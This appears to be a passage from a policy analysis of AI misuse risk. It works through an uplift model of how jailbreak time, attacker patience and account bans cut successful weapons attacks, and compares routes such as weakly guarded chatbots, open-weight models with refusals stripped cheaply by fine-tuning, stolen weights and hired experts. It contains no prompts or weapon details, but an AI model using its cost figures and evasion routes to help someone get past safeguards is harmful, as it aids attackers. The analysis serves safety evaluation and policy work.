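| p_pre(t) | The same chance with a model that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per week when nothing blocks him | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

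An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The distribution f(t) describes how many weeks attackers are willing to spend.

Only E(r) depends on the safeguards. To measure it, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and each member of the red team tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The result for each person is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer then adds a separate estimate of the time for account bans and combines the curves.

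The developer also has to extrapolate, because a real project may need far more requests than the red team has tried. For example, if a tester needs 10 hours for the first 20 requests, 300 requests might take about 10 hours with a universal jailbreak or 150 hours with narrow ones. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because this extrapolation is hard to get right.

### The formulas

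The uplift model has four equations:

(1) U = R(post) − R(none)

(2) R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

(3) R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

R(none) is the expected harm per year if the developer does not release the model, and R(post) is the expected harm per year if it releases the model with safeguards. The difference, U, is the harm the release adds. Each integral multiplies the chance of success after t weeks by the share of attackers who invest t weeks and sums over t, which gives the average chance of success per attempt. The formula then multiplies this average by the number of attempts and the damage per success.

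Equation 2 in the paper has p_pre where p_none should be. This must be a slip, because R(none) is defined as the risk with no AI model deployed. As printed, the equation could never give a positive U, since safeguards can't make an attacker more successful than he would be with an unprotected model.

Equation 4 gives an attacker's chance of success with a safeguarded model. Once he has had r requests answered, he has made the same progress as he would have with an unprotected model, but it took him longer because he also had to spend time evading the safeguards. For example, at 5 requests a week, he would get 50 answers from an unprotected model in 10 weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 50 requests takes 4 more weeks, he reaches the same chance of success after 14 weeks.

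Past plots give a rough check on the average chance of success without AI. Gupta and colleagues set thresholds for their evaluation using figures from POICN, a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 (55%) led to use of the agent and 11 (about 3%) caused 100 or more casualties. For 89 biological plots, the shares were about 26% and 4%. These rates are probably too high for a lone novice who wants to kill thousands. The data include organised groups and leave out vague plots. Casualties also presumably include the injured, in which case the Oregon food poisonings of 1984 would count as a success although they killed nobody.

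### A worked example

Suppose a project takes 20 weeks with the model's help, and everyone who puts in that time succeeds. Suppose also that there are 10 attempts a year and that each success kills 1,000 people. If attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, the share still working after t weeks is e^(−t/10), which is e^(−2), or 13.5%, at 20 weeks. Without AI the project takes 52 weeks, and only 0.6% would last that long.

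| Time needed to evade safeguards | Total time to succeed | Attackers who persist | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | 13.5% | 1,353 | 1,298 |
| 10 hours | 20.25 weeks | 13.2% | 1,320 | 1,265 |
| 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 5.0% | 498 | 443 |
| 23 weeks | 43 weeks | 1.4% | 136 | 81 |
| 32 weeks or more | 52 weeks, without AI | 0.6% | 55 | 0 |

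A jailbreak that takes 10 hours, a quarter of a 40-hour week, reduces the number of successes by 2.5%. One that takes 10 weeks reduces it by 63%, and one that takes 23 weeks reduces it by 90%. Beyond 32 weeks, extra evasion time doesn't reduce it further, because the attacker would finish sooner without the model. Equation 4 doesn't include this limit, so for longer evasion times it gives fewer than 55 deaths, which is too low because the attacker could work without AI.

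The assumption that everyone who persists succeeds is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the percentages. If only 1 in 100 of those who persist succeeded, with or without AI, every death figure would be a hundredth as large.

If attackers' patience is exponentially distributed with mean m, an evasion time of E cuts successes by a fraction 1 − e^(−E/m). The length of the project doesn't affect this fraction, except by determining when the attacker would be better off without AI. A developer therefore needs to compare the evasion time with how long attackers are willing to keep going, which nobody has measured. If their mean patience were a year instead of 10 weeks, 10 weeks of evasion would stop only 17% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded.

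The shape of the distribution of how long attackers persist matters as much as its mean. Suppose that everyone lasts two weeks, and that about 45% of those still working then give up each time the elapsed time doubles. The share who reach 20 weeks is again 13.5%, but those who remain are much less likely to quit, so ten weeks of evasion cuts successes by 30% instead of 63%. No safeguard could cut successes by more than 56%, because attackers facing a longer delay would work without AI instead. A few very persistent attackers could account for most of the danger, and delays deter them least.

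E(r) is a random variable, but the table treats it as fixed, which leaves out the lucky searches that weaken safeguards here too. If the time to find a jailbreak averages 10 weeks under the search model from the first section, safeguards cut successes by 50% instead of 63%. A 90% cut requires an average of 90 weeks instead of 23. A developer that reports only its red team's average time could therefore badly overstate how much its safeguards reduce risk.

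### Ten hours and the serious attacker

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to manage the risks of increasingly capable models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended a new version whose development he had led. He thought the earlier policy had made Claude more robust to jailbreaks for particular dangerous uses, but he was unsure whether this had been worth the effort.

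A critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, responded that practically every model can be jailbroken with about ten hours of effort. The critic argued that this would be at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon, because the rest of the project would take so much longer. The critic thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain no more than a moderate obstacle, but reported having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

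The worked example supports the critic's arithmetic. Ten hours is 1.25% of a 20-week project, and adding them prevents 2.5% of successes. For ten hours to prevent even 10%, attackers would have to give up after about 95 hours on average, and then only about 1 in 4,600 would last 20 weeks without the added hours. So if a jailbreak takes only ten hours in total, it makes little difference to anyone patient enough to finish the project.

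But an attacker may need more than ten hours. The critic was discussing narrow jailbreaks, and noted that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop. An attacker who relies on narrow jailbreaks may have to spend time developing a new one for each question. The table shows what happens to the 20-week project if it needs 100 requests (one per working day) or 300 (three per working day).

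| Evasion time | Cut in successes, 100 requests | Cut in successes, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, paid once | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 hour per request | 22% | 53% |
| 10 hours per request | 92% | 96%, the most possible |

At 10 hours per request, 300 requests would take 75 weeks of jailbreaking, so the attacker would be better off without AI. Reality is probably between the extremes. A narrow jailbreak that took 10 hours to find and worked on ten related questions would average one hour per request. Over 100 requests, that would cut successes by 22%, a substantial reduction, though most attackers who would have succeeded still would.

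The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the attacker's skill. Davies and his fellow specialists needed over seven hours for their slower biological jailbreak. A one-time requirement of seven hours would cut successes by less than 2%. If a novice needed ten times as long, the cut would be 16%, and if he needed a hundred times as long, it would be 83%.

Other participants in the exchange questioned the estimate. One thought the publicised jailbreak was weak evidence because it concerned a chemical weapon, and expected a jailbreak for a biological weapon to be significantly harder because the filters had improved. Another described a later bypass of the biology filters, since fixed, that took around 40 person-hours and worked in a range of settings. Having to spend 40 hours once would reduce successes in the example by about 10%.

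The strongest objection to this argument is that attackers can be detected. Even if a narrow jailbreak takes only about ten hours to find, the attacker has to send many requests, and the developer's monitoring could notice him on any of them. The uplift model counts bans as extra hours but leaves out arrest, which ends the attempt. A 20% chance of arrest during the search would stop eight times as many attackers as the ten lost hours would.

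An attacker without expertise may not know when he has got a correct answer. Clymer and colleagues consider three ways to handle this in a red-team test. The most realistic is to withhold the correct answers from the testers and penalise each wrong submission heavily, because a real novice would lose time acting on bad advice. The most cautious is to tell testers what the answer should contain. They choose a middle option, in which testers don't know the answers but can submit guesses every five minutes without penalty, as Anthropic did in a bounty programme. A novice without that feedback could achieve much less in ten hours than the red team does.

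### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that all can be made conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks of work to succeed | A model cuts the work to a few days | Too low |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time | A capable model attracts more attackers, or strong safeguards put some off | Too low or too high |
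| Attempts are independent of one another | Attackers share a jailbreak or copy a successful attack | Usually too low |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | A model makes attacks deadlier, or monitoring leads to arrests | Too low or too high |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They ask only for what they can't easily get elsewhere | Too low |
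| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and wouldn't gain from more | The developer assumes the wrong number | Depends on the direction of the error |

None of these is conservative by itself, so the developer has to add caution through the values it chooses and how it runs the tests. For example, Clymer and colleagues let the red team attempt the easiest requests first.

The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is one of the easiest to doubt, because more people may try to build a weapon if an AI model makes it look achievable. In the worked example, the release adds 443 deaths a year when evading the safeguards takes ten weeks. If the release also doubled attempts from 10 to 20, it would add 941. A developer can allow for this by using the number of attempts it would expect with an unprotected model, though that number may be very hard to estimate.

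The independence assumption matters less than it seems, because the expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success whether or not the attempts are related. But anything that changes those chances still matters. If one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, E(r) falls to almost zero for everyone else, and they all move to the top row of the table together. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team search public forums and black markets, and by updating the estimate while the model is in use.

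The assumption about requests understates an attacker's ability to adapt. Suppose he has 100 questions, each of which takes an hour of jailbreaking to get the model to answer, but 80 of them have answers in textbooks. Sending all 100 to the model would take him 100 hours. If he sent only the other 20, he would spend 20 hours on jailbreaking plus whatever time he needed for the textbooks. The uplift model would then overstate the delay unless the textbooks took him at least another 80 hours.

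Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the fixed number of requests, Q, at an upper bound to keep the safety case conservative, but in equation 4 this makes it less conservative. For a given p_pre(t), a higher Q means that the attacker needs more answers to succeed, so the calculation adds more evasion time. If evasion takes one hour per request, assuming 300 requests when the attacker needs 100 raises the estimated cut in successes from 22% to 53%. A cautious developer should therefore use a low estimate of Q in equation 4, and a high one wherever more answers from a jailbroken model could speed up the attacker.

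### Where the approach fails

The approach works best for projects that take weeks or months and need many answers. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify when an attacker can cause significant harm with a small number of requests. If an attack needs only three answers and each takes an hour to get past the safeguards, the three-hour delay prevents less than 1% of successes under the patience assumed above. GAO's investigators did roughly this kind of task when they asked chatbots for attack plans. Carrying out a plan takes much more work, but an attacker who could finish that work in under two weeks wouldn't count as making an attempt.

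Fast attacks are also a problem because the safety case depends on the developer noticing a new jailbreak and repairing the safeguards while attackers are still working. That doesn't help if attackers need only a few days to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

Some kinds of harm can happen in so many ways that no list of requests could represent them all. There may be thousands of ways to damage a computer network, for example. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is unusually easy to get help with, or unusually similar to legitimate work. If users can't jailbreak the model for that task, they probably can't for the others, but the developer would need evidence for this.

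Even where the approach fits, Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They warn that too much caution is also a mistake, because a developer whose estimates are always alarming would be raising false alarms. The equations can also account for measures that make society more resilient, such as better defences for critical infrastructure, which reduce the damage per success or the chance of success without changing the evasion time.

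### Other models of misuse risk

Estimates of how an AI model changes the number and severity of attacks could fill some of the gaps. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It first estimates these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then how they would change as AI models scored higher on two hacking benchmarks.

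In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI models raised the total risk. No single factor explained most of the increase, which is evidence against assuming that AI affects only the time an attempt takes. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and experts simulated by language models covered the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of the added risk than the human experts did, and the difference grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

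Their inputs are benchmark scores, so a developer would need something like equation 4 to add the cost of a jailbreak. Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to misuse. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) simulates attacks based on a model's answers and calculates the expected casualties. It compares a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B, with a version that had weaker guardrails. The altered version did slightly worse on a standard knowledge test, but it gave harmful instructions that scored 568 expected casualties a year for the nerve agent sarin and 17.5 for anthrax.

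Those totals are hard to believe. Both are about 30 times the underlying score, which suggests that the researchers assumed around 30 attempts a year. Aum Shinrikyo's far better-resourced attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, so an average of 568 casualties a year from a small model that anyone can download would be surprising, even if casualties include the injured. The ranking of models may still be useful even if the totals are wrong.

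The step from capability to harm is particularly uncertain in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts evidence that the probability of success rises steadily with model capability with evidence on biological uplift, which it describes as ambiguous, uneven and different at each stage of an attack. The score on a virology benchmark rose from about 30% for a 2024 model to about 52% for a 2026 model, while the assessment of uplift rose only from no significant uplift to "modest". A developer therefore can't infer p_pre(t) from a benchmark score. Karnofsky describes the same uncertainty at Anthropic, which tightened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

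*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly harm from lone attackers or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Its model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

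He then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti also doubles the share of graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates. In their median estimate, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

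If attackers were as patient as the worked example assumes, requiring them to spend ten hours on a single jailbreak would reduce Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths by about 350, or 2.5%. He values the harm from 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, so this reduction would be worth about $3 billion a year. If his estimate is right, even a ten-hour delay could justify a large safeguards budget.

His range for the 14,000 is 1,200 to 305,000. Across that range, the same ten hours would save about 30 to 7,500 lives a year. These figures don't account for uncertainty about how patient attackers are or how long a jailbreak really takes.

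## The next-best route and what it costs

The uplift model's estimates of how many lives a delay could save assume that the attacker can't get the same help from another AI model. If he could get it from another model for $300, a developer that raised its own attack cost from $300 to $30,000 would save nobody, because he would use the other model. His next-best route might be a rival company's chatbot, an open-weight model, stolen parameters, a human expert, or doing the work without AI.

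### How alternatives cap a safeguard's value

The attacker's alternative is often less useful than the model he wanted, which affects how much protection a safeguard can give. Suppose he values success at $10 million, and model A would raise his chance of success by 5 percentage points and model B by 2. Model A's help is then worth $500,000 to him and model B's $200,000. If breaking model B costs $300, he will pay up to $300,300 to break model A, because A's help is worth $300,000 more. Above that price he switches to B. An attacker with only $30,000 switches once breaking A costs more than that.

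However much A's developer spends, it can't leave the attacker worse off than he would be using model B. Moving him from A to B is still useful because it cuts the help he gets from 5 points to 2. But if B becomes as capable as A, the price at which he switches falls from $300,300 to $300, and A's safeguards no longer protect anyone from him.

### Weaker-guarded commercial models

The easiest alternative is another company's chatbot. FAR.AI's estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses this spread to argue that the whole group is only about as safe as its weakest members. An attacker doesn't need to know which model is weakest. Grok 4.5 cost $58 on average to break, so if he spends up to $300 on each of the four models, he has a 99% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for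 Grok 4.5, at a total cost of $1,200 or less.

Improving a model that is already hard to break does not stop an attacker, because he can use a weaker one. If SpaceXAI made Grok 4.5 as hard to break as Claude Fable 5, the cost of his cheapest route would rise from $58 to $278, the average cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google DeepMind then made Gemini equally hard to break, the cost would rise to more than $14,200. Most of the benefit comes only when the last weak model improves, so the company that goes first gets little visible credit.

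The argument holds only for models that can answer well, because an old model that answers every question badly doesn't make good advice easier to get. The argument also depends on attackers trying more than one company's models. Some evidently do, since the Boko Haram members in the Cambridge research used five companies' products.

In biology the gap between companies may be much smaller than a hundredfold. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, although FAR.AI claims in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain. According to more recent figures from Gray Swan, one jailbreak attempt has a 2.9% chance of getting help with biological weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons the chances were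 1.4% and 5.7%. An attacker would therefore need about twice as many attempts on the OpenAI model in biology and four times as many in chemistry, which gives them little reason to prefer one company to another.

Success rates vary more across a larger group of models. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the strongest of 24 models and 11.4% against the weakest. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants broke any model. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but these success rates probably still make the task look easier than it would be for an ordinary person.

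### Open-weight models

The weakest model in that contest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This matters a good deal to a company that wants to run such a model for its customers, but less to a misuser, who can download the model and remove its refusals altogether instead of manipulating it with prompts.

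His main obstacle is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to eight months, based on external data, and says it has narrowed over the past two years. That estimate is for general performance. The gap in biology could be larger if an open model's developer left hazardous material out of the training data, or smaller if it didn't.

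Removing refusals costs very little. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs* measures what a model can do once they are gone. It multiplies the share of hazardous biology questions a model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests would score 0.07. If removing refusals raised compliance to 95% without any loss of knowledge, the model would score 0.67. FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that compliance rose sharply after removal. The gap between the scores before and after removal widened with model size, because larger models know more.

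One of FAR.AI's two removal methods used only 51 training examples. If each example were 500 tokens long and training went over the set ten times, the model would process 255,000 tokens. Training takes roughly three times as many operations as reading, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 × 10^17 operations. At the chip prices assumed in the first section, that would cost about 60 cents, or $6 if the chips ran at a tenth of their rated speed.

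Running a large model costs more than stripping its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, 100 hours would cost $2,600. A novice with $30,000 could afford that, and it is well under FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of attacking the strongest commercial models.

Researchers have tried to make protections in a model's parameters survive retraining, which is called tamper resistance, but the results so far are discouraging. Righetti and colleagues cite work in which minor changes to the training settings defeated two such defences, TAR and RepNoise. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. In 2025 the Deep Ignorance project used this approach on language models with about 7 billion parameters,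 which withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous text. By the same calculation as above, that much retraining would cost about $70 at the chips' full speed, and perhaps $200 in practice.

Retraining a model a hundred times larger would cost $7,000 to $20,000 if it took the same number of tokens. But larger models often learn from fewer examples, so the cost might rise much more slowly than size. Computing also gets cheaper. If better hardware and training methods cut the price fourfold a year, a protection would have to cost $640,000 to remove today in order to still cost $10,000 to remove in three years.

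The cost of training an equivalent model also limits how much protection tamper resistance can provide, since nobody would pay more than that to undo it. That cost is falling for specialised biological models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2.

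Data is much harder to replace. The public database of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost around $12 billion. Righetti and colleagues therefore want to restrict access to new datasets on dangerous viruses, and they expect such limits to hold up better than protections inside a model. But their weekend experiment with Evo 2 used public data, so the restrictions could only cover data that scientists have not yet published. They also note that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases come with the biosecurity tests that more than 100 researchers have endorsed.

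### Theft, hired experts and working without AI

A stolen model has no filters and no company monitoring its use. If a careful company can protect its parameters as well as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it could protect its technical secrets, stealing them would take an operation at RAND's level 4, with about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. A disloyal employee might manage it for far less. A state with those resources can jailbreak a commercial model much more cheaply, so theft makes sense mainly for heavy, secret use. For everyone else, the danger is that a thief might publish the model, which would immediately reduce its attack cost to the price of running it, as with an open model.

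A hired expert can supply judgement that a novice lacks, but he expects payment for his time and for the risk of prison. At $100 an hour, 20 weeks of full-time help costs $80,000, nearly three times a novice's budget. If the expert also sees a 10% chance of a prison sentence and counts the sentence as a $5 million loss, he would want another $500,000. Aum Shinrikyo avoided this expense because its scientists were believers. An attacker without followers has to approach strangers, and any of them might call the police.

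Working without AI costs no extra money, but it may take longer or fail more often, to a degree that differs by field. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues based all nine of their scenarios on attacks that people carry out without AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the baseline risk without AI, using the historical frequency of attacks, incident reports and an expert's review of every scenario.

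There are few past biological attacks to learn from, and experiments supply only some of the missing evidence. In the Boston laboratory trial, novices with only the internet completed the core tasks about as often as those with mid-2025 models. If that were still true, a novice's next-best route would be a search engine, and the cost of attacking a model would not matter. But novices are unlikely to do as well without AI in work on a computer, where those using it answered correctly more than three times as often.

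The table puts the routes side by side. The prices for running a large model and hiring an expert come from the illustrations above.

| Route | Money | Time | What else it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded commercial model | $58 to a few hundred dollars | Hours to days | A capable model, and an account that survives |
| Open-weight model | A few dollars to strip, about $2,600 for 100 hours of use | A wait of four to eight months for the latest abilities | Some skill in machine learning |
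| Stolen parameters | Up to $10 million | Up to a year | About 100 specialists, or an insider |
| Hired expert | $80,000 in wages, perhaps $500,000 more for the risk | Weeks to months | Someone willing who won't report him |
| No AI | Nothing extra | 32 more weeks in the worked example | His own skill |

For most attackers the cheapest routes are in the top two rows, and a single developer controls neither of them.

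### Severity scales

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of a dangerous model should assess the risk it adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Two new scales apply this comparison to individual jailbreaks, but only for cyberattacks.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after a suspension. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

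- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond scanners, public hacking tools and other available models
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum puts the jailbreak in a band from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may move a jailbreak to a higher band if the sum understates the danger, but never to a lower one. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

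Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Finding it with a jailbroken model today would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, the top of the scale, while help with a standard database attack that any tutorial covers rates CJS-0, the bottom.

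Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It accepts that the model may find vulnerabilities that other models can also find, because the people who fix software benefit from knowing about them. Its filters still block many requests to find these, as a margin of safety.

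The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026, similarly scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware. Capability gain limits how much the other three scores can count. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero for gain, because criminals already sell that service and less protected models will help with it. It could score higher if it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. A gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one with no safeguards.

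According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the Forum intends the scores to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and it invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. A score of zero means that ordinary procedures are enough to deal with a jailbreak, not that a developer can ignore it.

Both scales compare abilities more carefully than prices. A flaw in the Chrome browser, RAND's example, might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A jailbreak that found one for $100 would help a criminal with $10,000 far more than a state that can already pay the full price. If raters take "available by other means" literally, they might rate the jailbreak zero, although the cheapest alternative costs fifty times what the criminal has. Anthropic's draft, as Mitchell describes it, deals with this better because it also counts a jailbreak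 as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attack needs.

Anthropic's raters also add the four scores together, while an attacker would weigh a jailbreak's value to him (gain and breadth) against the difficulty of finding and using it. A jailbreak that offers an enormous gain but takes months to find could get the same total as one that offers a modest gain and is on a public forum. A state might want the first and a teenager the second, so a developer can learn little from a single rating about which attackers to worry about.

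### When the baseline drifts

If a regulator compares each new model only with those already available, the total risk can grow even though every developer passes. Suppose attackers kill 100 people a year before any AI model is available, and the regulator allows any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. After twelve releases that each raise it by the full 10%, the expected toll is 314 deaths a year. If the regulator had instead used the world without AI as its baseline and capped the toll at 150, it would have stopped the fifth release, which would have raised the toll to 161.

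*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially objects to approving an open-weight model on the grounds that the model is only slightly riskier than the last one, which it calls a slippery slope. The problem is clearest with open releases because nobody can withdraw them, so each becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next.

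Companies may also behave worse because they expect their rivals to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours judging AI by the risk it adds when people already face that kind of risk, but it warns that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could make every company reckless. It also recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's policy formally allowed the company to consider added risk relative to competitors when justifying a release. Every company assessed scored below 25% on setting limits that outsiders could check.

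Older safety standards don't have this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites an international guide that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under that definition, a car with bad brakes is just as dangerous whether or not other manufacturers also sell cars with bad brakes.

The reply is that blocking help anyone can already get protects no one. If ten models will find a software flaw, an eleventh that refuses stops no attacks, but it does stop a hospital's engineers from using it to find and fix the flaw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it warns that most evaluations never compare a model with what is already available, so developers often assert that a model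 adds little risk without measuring it. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release can miss later harm, because users can retrain an open model, and a model that reasons better can make old information easier to use.

The reply is right about one developer's choice on one day, when it can't change what others have already released, but the objection is right about the combined effect of all those choices. A developer can account for both by using two baselines. To decide which jailbreak to fix first, it can compare the help each one gives with what is available now. To decide whether to release a model at all, it can compare the world after release with a world without AI, as Clymer and colleagues' uplift model does.

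An open-weight model will stay available, so it belongs in any baseline. A commercial model whose safeguards can be broken for $58 is an alternative only until its developer fixes it. If other companies relax their own safeguards because of that model, fixing it will no longer help, because by then several models will be weak.

### How long a high attack cost lasts

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's safeguards no longer keep attackers from the abilities the two share. Open-weight models lag by four to eight months, so safeguards protect each new ability for only a few months. During that time, an attacker can break the safeguards, work without AI, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

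In the previous section's example, a project takes 20 weeks with the model's help and 52 without it, and attackers give up after 10 weeks on average. The table shows how much the safeguards cut successes among attackers who start at a steady rate between the closed model's release and the arrival of an equivalent open one, assuming each takes the quickest route.

| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Open models trail by 4 months | Open models trail by 8 months |
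|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 weeks | 48% | 56% |
| No one can evade them | 53% | 72% |

With a four-month lag, safeguards that take ten weeks to evade do almost as well as perfect ones, because many attackers would rather wait for the open model than spend longer on a jailbreak. Perfect safeguards gain more from a longer lag. At the death rates in the worked example, they would save about 240 lives per release with a four-month lag and about 650 with an eight-month lag. A developer that already holds off attackers for ten weeks might therefore prevent more harm by persuading makers of open models to delay or filter a release than by strengthening its own safeguards.

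These figures are probably too high for a well-organised attacker, who could spend the wait buying equipment and practising. They also assume the attacker knows that a suitable open model is coming. If developers kept the most dangerous abilities out of open models, those models could lag in these abilities for years, and a high attack cost would remain useful for as long.

Whether any of the protection outlasts the lag depends on what defenders do during it. In cybersecurity, they can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before an open model can find them, and attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has repaired. Defences against a pathogen take much longer. The hardest measures in RAND's biosecurity strategy would take more than four years to build, at least six times as long as the lag.

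## Detection, bans and patching as costs to the attacker

An attacker takes no risk by waiting for an open-weight model, but he does take one by trying to jailbreak a commercial model, because the developer can see what he sends. Each further attempt costs a few cents in computing, but if the developer watches for jailbreak attempts, each failure may also lead to a ban or a police investigation. Anthropic relied on this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to shut down quickly any that worked.

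### What a ban adds to the price

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer bans the account after a failed attempt with probability b. After any attempt, the attacker has succeeded, lost his account, or can try again on the same account, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − b). Summing over all the attempts he might make, the chance that one account gives him a success before the ban is

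p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)).

The average number of accounts he needs is the inverse of this, which simplifies to 1 + b(1 − p)/p.

Gray Swan put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% per attempt. If b is 5% (an illustrative figure), each account has a 22% chance of success, and the attacker needs an average of 4.5 accounts and about 71 attempts. At 10 cents each, the attempts would cost about $7. The table shows what he would spend on accounts if a new one cost $20, and if it cost $500 because the developer checks identities.

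| Chance of a ban per failed attempt | Accounts needed | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | $34 | $850 |
| 5% | 4.5 | $90 | $2,300 |
| 20% | 15 | $300 | $7,500 |
| 50% | 36 | $720 | $18,000 |

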